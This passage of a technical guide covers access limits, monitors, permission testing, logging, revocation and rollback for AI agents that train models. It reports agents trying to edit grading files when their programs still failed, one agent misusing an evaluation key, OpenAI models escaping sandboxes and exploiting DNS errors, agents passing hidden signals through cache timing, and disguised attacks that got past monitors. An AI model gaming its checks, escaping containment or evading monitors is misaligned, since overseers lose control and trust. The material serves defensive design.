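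That assumption is reasonable if the monitor runs on a separate machine. The first term is harder to keep small. If the monitor misjudges one action in 100,000, the bound for a run of 10,000 actions is 10%. Qin, Luan and colleagues acknowledge that no monitor can be perfect for every possible program.

The proof also covers an agent that adapts to the monitor, but only if the monitor's error rate still holds against that agent. A test with fixed attacks can't establish that it does.

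In the tests, two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, had to repair faulty programs. In all 12 runs on the models' hardest tasks, the agent without a monitor tried to edit the grading file after repeated messages that the program still failed. Across all tasks, the rate of such attempts was 27% for Mistral and 31% for Qwen. None of these edits produced a passing result. With the monitor, no forbidden edit went through.

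The monitor didn't prevent honest work. Qwen solved one task in 12 of 12 runs with the monitor and 9 of 12 without it. On the hardest tasks, neither model found a real solution with or without the monitor.

The count of zero forbidden edits is limited evidence that the monitor works, because the monitor that blocked the edits also defined which edits counted as forbidden. A better test used 32 attacks that disguised a forbidden action, for example with a misleading label or a link to another file. Blocking actions by name let 75% of the attacks through, and checking the file path before the action ran let 25% through. A monitor that also checked which file the program actually opened stopped all 32.

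That monitor watched only one process, but training code often starts several and relies on compiled GPU libraries. The company would need a broader monitor for its coding agent. The paper suggests one but doesn't test it.

A larger limitation for training is that the identity deliberately leaves out the model's weights, so somebody could replace the whole model without changing the identity hash. Testing the model's behavior may not reveal the change. When the researchers put 24 questions about safe conduct to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both gave the same answers every time. The company should therefore also pin a hash of the weights, and list writing to the production model's folder as an effect that only the person responsible for promotion may cause.

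*Governable Individuals* (2026) uses the same kind of monitor for robots and other physical agents that keep learning. It points out that capability systems rely on the holder of a right staying the same. After retraining, the support agent would have the same name and tokens but different weights. Revoking its old tokens at each promotion and issuing new ones only after the tests would address this.

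Monitoring an agent's actions doesn't show what a model will learn from training data. If the support agent may write training examples, adding a harmful one looks like any other permitted edit. The company therefore still needs its rule that the support agent may not choose or label its training data, even with fixed limits in place.

### OpenAI's offline training

OpenAI has applied network limits on a much larger scale. During reinforcement learning, its most advanced models act as agents that run code and use tools, and training updates their weights based on the results. The models therefore use tools before anyone has finished testing how they behave.

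In July 2026, models in an internal test escaped a sandbox (an isolated testing environment) through a software flaw and breached Hugging Face. The models were running without their usual safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then reduced the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for logging, measurements and authentication.

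Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new monitoring rules that OpenAI announced in August. Automated tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

The next failure came in September. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a model had exploited an error in the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The model reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused its frontier training on September 20.

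The monitoring system had detected the model's behavior, and a person had acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down about two and a half hours later, as NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its training environment. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still had limited internet access. They also found ways to escape from virtual machines, which are simulated computers that isolate a program from the physical machine. Some agents exchanged messages by changing the contents of a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load, the kind of hidden signal that Lampson warned about in 1973. OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use without its monitors detecting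 it.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, with a rule against live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security as the reasons for the rule. The company combines virtual machines, sandboxes that restrict a model's privileges, and a network barrier around the whole cluster. Models practice browsing on stored copies of web pages and may communicate only with approved agents.

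Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that OpenAI plans to keep the rule until better safeguards justify more access. OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve, so outsiders can't judge whether a later decision to restore access is justified.

OpenAI has also changed how it stops a run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room, which gives every research job an identification number. The servers that run the models check this number before producing output. If a monitor ends the job, the servers start refusing its requests within 35 seconds. They also refuse all requests if Control Room is unavailable. Jobs that involve agents need an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that the work is safe enough to run.

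The servers enforce the stop because researchers change their own code too often for that code to enforce it reliably. If the servers cut off the model behind the company's coding agent, the agent could not write new commands, but a training script it had already started would keep running on the GPU. The company therefore also needs a way to shut down the machine.

### What the limits cost

OpenAI's controls have slowed its research. In August, OpenAI wrote that securing its training environments had caused great cost and delays, and in November it said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It reported these effects before there was any estimate of how much harm the controls had prevented, so we can't tell from its account whether each control was worthwhile. The July breach and the September escape are still good reasons to isolate models that can find unknown software flaws.

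A company that trains small models for one job may need only a few base models and datasets, rather than an offline copy of the web. Removing the OpenAI key from the agent's machine and storing the test tickets elsewhere take some setup time, but the agent needs neither the key nor the tickets for legitimate work.

Blocking the internet disrupts the agent's work more. In the Python run, Opus 4.5 used the web to find its dataset and download a missing configuration file. With access only to the company's server, it would have failed at both steps unless somebody had already put the files there. If a person takes an hour to approve each missing file, two requests would use up a fifth of a 10-hour run. The company can reduce this delay by having the agent do a trial run first, then adding the files it requests to the server before the real run begins.

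Shorter runs may lower scores only slightly, depending on the agent. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5's scores stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max's kept rising until the tenth hour. Even one hour raised average scores from 7.5% to about 10–12%. The company could start with five hours and allow more only if the model is still improving on the practice tickets.

The limits make less sense for open-ended research, where nobody can list the useful datasets in advance and the project may aim to find unexpected sources. In that case, the company could split the work between two agents. One would search the web and collect public data without access to a GPU or any customer tickets. The other would train offline on the data that passed review. The main remaining risk would be a poisoned dataset that the reviewer missed.

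The company already has a managed job that works for the ticket sorter. The coding agent has to improve on it by enough to justify the cost of the GPU time, the extra machine and the hours staff spend reading its scripts. A trial on last month's tickets would show whether it does, without using the resulting model to serve customers.

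## Testing the limits and responding when they fail

As written, the support agent's policies now block unapproved models, batch jobs, imports and training. To find out whether they work, the company has to attempt each forbidden action itself, with real requests. A malformed request is a poor test because the server may reject it before checking permissions.

### One attempt for every credential and every layer

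1. List the forbidden acts. These are the inventory rows that the company closed or gave to someone else.
2. List every type of credential that could carry the agent's rights, including types that the agent doesn't use today.
3. In a test account, confirm that each act succeeds when no rule forbids it. Otherwise an expired key or a misspelled model name can pass for a working rule.
4. Turn on one layer of rules at a time, and attempt every act with every type of credential.
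5. Record which layer refused. AWS's error messages name it, for example "explicit deny in a service control policy".
6. Turn on all the layers and check that the permitted calls still work.

Step 4 matters because a layer that works can hide one that doesn't. Sonrai Security's *Cracks in the Bedrock* describes a gap that only this kind of test would have found. In January 2026 a researcher there used an SCP to deny every action in Mantle, the newer Bedrock service, and then sent a model the same question in three ways. An ordinary request signed with AWS credentials failed, as did one made with a short-term key, which lasts up to 12 hours and has the rights of whoever made it. But the model answered the request made with a long-term key, which belongs to an AWS user and can last indefinitely.

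The researcher spent most of an hour looking for a mistake in the setup, then denied the same actions in the user's own policy. That blocked the long-term key, so the problem was in how AWS applied the SCP. Further tests covered seven actions.

| How the caller authenticates | Denied in the user's own policy | Denied in an SCP |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request | 6 of 6 blocked | 6 of 6 blocked |
| Short-term key | 7 of 7 blocked | 7 of 7 blocked |
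| Long-term key | 7 of 7 blocked | **0 of 7 blocked** |

(The seventh action is the use of a key, which doesn't apply to signed requests.)

AWS says the gap lasted from December 4, 2025, to January 26, 2026, and that it identified no affected customers. AWS announced the new endpoints on December 4 in *Amazon Bedrock now supports Responses API from OpenAI* (2025). Sonrai found the gap on January 19 and reported it the next day. Sonrai dates full enforcement to January 29, three days later than AWS does, and confirmed the fix on February 5.

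Sonrai Security calls the problem relatively minor because few customers use long-term keys and few actions were open to the bypass. That seems fair. The seven actions included sending requests to models but not fine-tuning or importing them. Still, a user with permission to call Mantle and to create a long-term key could have reached any model that was blocked only by an SCP.

An SCP that banned using long-term keys would not have helped on Mantle, because using a key was one of the seven actions that got through. Banning people from creating such keys is safer, because that permission belongs to a different AWS service.

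AWS now lists 37 actions for Mantle, including fine-tuning and importing. A script can make the 220 attempts needed to test them all in the same way, but the support agent needs a shorter list.

| Forbidden act | Harmless attempt | Expected reason for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Call an unapproved model | One-word prompt to a cheap model | Explicit Deny |
| Call a model through Mantle | The same prompt | Explicit Deny |
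| Run a batch job | A small file of invented tickets | Explicit Deny |
| Train a model | A job on a small invented dataset | Nothing allows it |
| Import a model | A small open model | Nothing allows it |
| Promote a model | An update to a spare deployment | Nothing allows it |
| Turn off logging | Deleting the test account's logging settings | Nothing allows it |

The last four refusals are more fragile because they disappear as soon as somebody attaches a broader policy to the agent's role, so the company should repeat the tests after every policy change. It should also repeat them on a schedule, because the Mantle gap opened when no customer had changed anything. Sonrai found the gap 46 days after the launch. A weekly test could have found it within a week if somebody had added Mantle to the list.

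Long-term keys belong to users, but the agent runs under a role, so testing a long-term key with the agent's policies requires a test user with the same policies. OpenAI recommends checking both the API and the dashboard from a non-owner account. An owner's broad rights could make a badly restricted role appear to work. An OpenAI request needs the permission on both the key and the user, so the company should remove one at a time and check that each removal blocks the call.

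### Testing how a model behaves

Testing each combination of credential and request once is usually enough for a permission rule, because the result stays the same until someone changes the setup. The agent's own choices need repeated tests, because a model can behave differently each time. For example, if the support agent's permissions allow it to call the large model, the company has to run it on many easy tickets and count how often it calls that model.

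If the agent does this at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no case in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs with no violation | Upper bound on the rate | Violations a day it still allows, at 20,000 tickets |
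|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16% for 3,000 runs. The company should choose *n* before it starts and count every run, because a tester who keeps repeating the batch will eventually get one with no violations.

The bound holds only for work that resembles the test, so a test made of three thousand copies of one ticket gives a bound for that ticket alone. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker, who can keep rewording a ticket until one version works.

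The runs also have to last as long as the real task. The agent in PostTrainBench that misused its evaluation key had followed the rule for hours first, so a one-hour test would have missed the problem. For the coding agent, 3,000 runs of 10 hours would take 30,000 GPU hours and cost up to $90,000. Keeping the key off the agent's machine makes that measurement unnecessary, and a few attempts are enough to check that the key is gone.

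A bound is no longer valid once the model, prompt, tools or task changes. The ticket sorter therefore needs another 3,000 runs after each promotion, which is practical because each run is one short call. If the large model's name is an alias, the provider can change the model behind it and invalidate the bound without the company doing anything.

### What to log

Tests cover the acts that somebody thought of, and logs can show the others. The four acts need different records.

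| Act | What to record |
|---|---|
| Invocation | Caller, time, model requested, model that answered, tokens, ticket number, and the text if privacy rules permit |
| Job creation | Submitter, base model, hash of the data, method, grader, settings, service role, and the ID of the resulting model |
| Import | Source, publisher, hash of every file, and who approved it |
| Promotion | Old and new versions, time, test results, and who approved it |

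AWS CloudTrail records who called which operation. Model invocation logging, a separate system, can also keep the full prompt and answer, but it is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*.

CloudTrail logs model calls on Bedrock's standard endpoint at no extra charge. For calls through Bedrock's Mantle endpoint, the company has to switch logging on and pay for it, as AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains. Mantle's events also have a different source name, so they won't trigger existing alerts that look for Bedrock's name as the event source.

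Invocation logging doesn't cover Mantle. In AWS re:Post's *Bedrock Mantle Endpoint Activity Missing from CloudWatch Model Invocation Logs*, a customer with logging turned on found Mantle usage on the bill but not in the logs. Since August 2026, companies that use OpenAI's models on Bedrock have been able to avoid this gap by calling them through the standard endpoint, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) says works with invocation logging.

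Training is better covered. By default, CloudTrail records each fine-tuning job on Mantle with its base model, its training file and, for reinforcement runs, the grading function. But AWS lists no event for importing a customized model or linking one to a project. The company should try both in a test account to see whether CloudTrail records them. If it doesn't, the program that imports and promotes models has to write its own records.

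In the invocation log, Bedrock fills in the caller's identity itself, but the caller supplies the optional metadata tags, so an agent could label its calls as another team's. The model field holds the ID used for the call, but the ticket sorter calls a deployment whose model can change. The company therefore needs dated promotion records to work out whether version 7 or version 8 sorted a given ticket.

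An agent that can alter the logs, or an attacker acting through it, can hide everything else the agent does. Bedrock has a separate permission for switching off invocation logging, `DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration`, and the `bedrock:*` policy that a developer once left on the support agent included it. The agent should have neither this permission nor the matching "Put" permission, which could be used to send the logs to a place that nobody monitors. Detection.fyi's rule *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* detects both changes from CloudTrail records. Its guidance for investigators includes checking that the organization still owns and monitors the log destination.

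AWS delivers invocation logs only to the account and Region where the calls took place. A company that wants the logs to survive an attack on that account has to copy them to another account. If the company trains a later model on the stored calls, tampering with the logs can also corrupt that model.

A person or program also has to read the logs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power used by the company's automated monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the model activity it monitors. A ticket sorter needs far less. Counting calls per model, failed attempts at forbidden acts and changes to logging each day would take almost no computing power, and any failed attempt or logging change could trigger an immediate alert.

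### How long revocation takes

Once somebody notices a problem, the agent keeps its rights until a person or program decides to remove them and the change takes effect. If it makes *r* calls a second, the number of calls it can still make is

*N* = *r* × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect).

OpenAI says that role changes can take up to 30 minutes to take effect. In that time, the runaway support agent from the budget example could make 18,000 calls at 10 calls a second and use 54 million tokens, 12 times its daily cap. A cap enforced at the gateway would stop it much sooner, so budgets also protect the company while it waits for a revocation to take effect.

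| What causes the delay | Length | Calls at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway that checks the key on every request | None | No new calls |
| A gateway that reuses each check for 35 seconds | 35 seconds | 350 |
| An OpenAI role change, at its slowest | 30 minutes | 18,000 |
| Staff who are unsure whether to act | 2.5 hours | 90,000 |

OpenAI's 30-minute figure is for changes to roles and groups, and deleting the key may work faster. The company running the agent can time both methods by sending a cheap request every second after each change and noting when the last one succeeds.

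Disabling the agent's key at the gateway is the better first step. It leaves the provider's key active, so other applications keep working. But it doesn't stop requests the gateway has already forwarded, and it doesn't block a second key that bypasses the gateway.

The 35 seconds in the table is the longest delay in OpenAI's Control Room. Raj attributes it to a cache, which OpenAI needs because of the volume of requests. A company with one support agent doesn't have that volume, so it can check every request. It has to choose what happens when the check fails. Refusing every request, as Control Room does, would hold up about 830 tickets an hour.

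Deciding how to respond often takes longer than any technical step. The 2.5 hours in the table come from OpenAI's September incident, when the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The 35-second shutdown time starts only when Control Room receives the instruction, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

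The company should therefore agree in advance which events, such as an attempt to start a training job, will disable the key without a meeting. The support agent has no legitimate reason to start one, and a false alarm would only delay some tickets.

Only someone with ordinary AWS credentials can switch a long-term Bedrock key off and on again, so the person on call needs those credentials ready. Nobody can prevent an identity from generating short-term keys, so the company has to deny their use or cancel the session that produced them. Canceling the session isn't enough if the agent can start a new one.

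The sample policy in AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* blocks API keys only for Bedrock's older actions, so a responder who copied it could leave a compromised key working on Mantle. AWS's *Control permissions for generating and using Amazon Bedrock API keys* says to block keys for both the older actions and Mantle.

### Recovering from a bad fine-tune

Revoking a key stops an agent, but a bad model stays in use until somebody takes it out of service. Suppose the company promotes version 8 of the ticket sorter and learns a week later that the new version misfiles tickets containing a certain phrase.

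1. **Stop serving it.** The person responsible for promotion takes version 8 off the production deployment, and new tickets wait or go to staff. If other applications use the model, they have to stop too. For a customized model on Mantle, AWS provides one action that lists the projects tied to it and another that removes it from a project. The company should keep a copy of the bad model where no application can call it, because investigators will need it.
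2. **Restore the previous version.** Version 7 goes back behind the same deployment name, together with the prompt and settings that it used. Somebody should first test it on the faulty tickets, since the fault may be older than version 8. If version 7 is ready, one change to the deployment can complete this step and the first together.
3. **Trace the models that learned from it.** The company starts a list with version 8. It adds every model that somebody trained from version 8's weights or on its answers, then every model trained from those, until the list stops growing. Each model on the list stays out of use until it passes tests for the fault.
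4. **Revoke the job's credentials.** These include the service role's access to data, the submission program's right to start jobs and any key that an agent used to prepare the dataset. If an attacker may still have them, this step comes first.
5. **Retrain from a clean parent.** The parent has to be a model that isn't on the list. For the ticket sorter, this is the original Nova model. The company removes the bad examples, has someone review the new dataset and puts the result through the usual promotion tests.

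The third step can extend to the monthly training data, which use the category that staff recorded when they closed each ticket. If staff often accept the model's suggestion without checking it, version 8's mistakes are already in next month's labels. The company should exclude that week's tickets or have somebody relabel them.

All of this depends on records made before anything went wrong. The company needs the old version itself, not just its number, as well as the date of each promotion, the parent and data of every model, and the identity that ran each job. If nobody recorded which datasets contain model-written answers, the third step becomes guesswork, and the cautious choice is to suspend every model trained since version 8 went into use.

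Restoring version 7 fixes the sorting of future tickets only, and version 8 has already sorted 140,000. If staff know which phrase triggers the fault and the invocation log kept the tickets' text, they can search the log for the phrase and correct the tickets that contain it. If they don't know the trigger, the company can have version 7 sort all 140,000 tickets again and compare the results. If the two versions disagree on 8% of them, staff have 11,200 tickets to check, which takes about 93 hours at 30 seconds each.

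A rollback can't undo some kinds of harm. A customer whose urgent complaint waited a week in the wrong queue may have left. If a model had repeated another customer's private details in a reply, restoring the old weights wouldn't remove those details from the recipient's inbox. The company also can't withdraw weights that somebody has downloaded, or correct a model that another company trained on version 8's answers.
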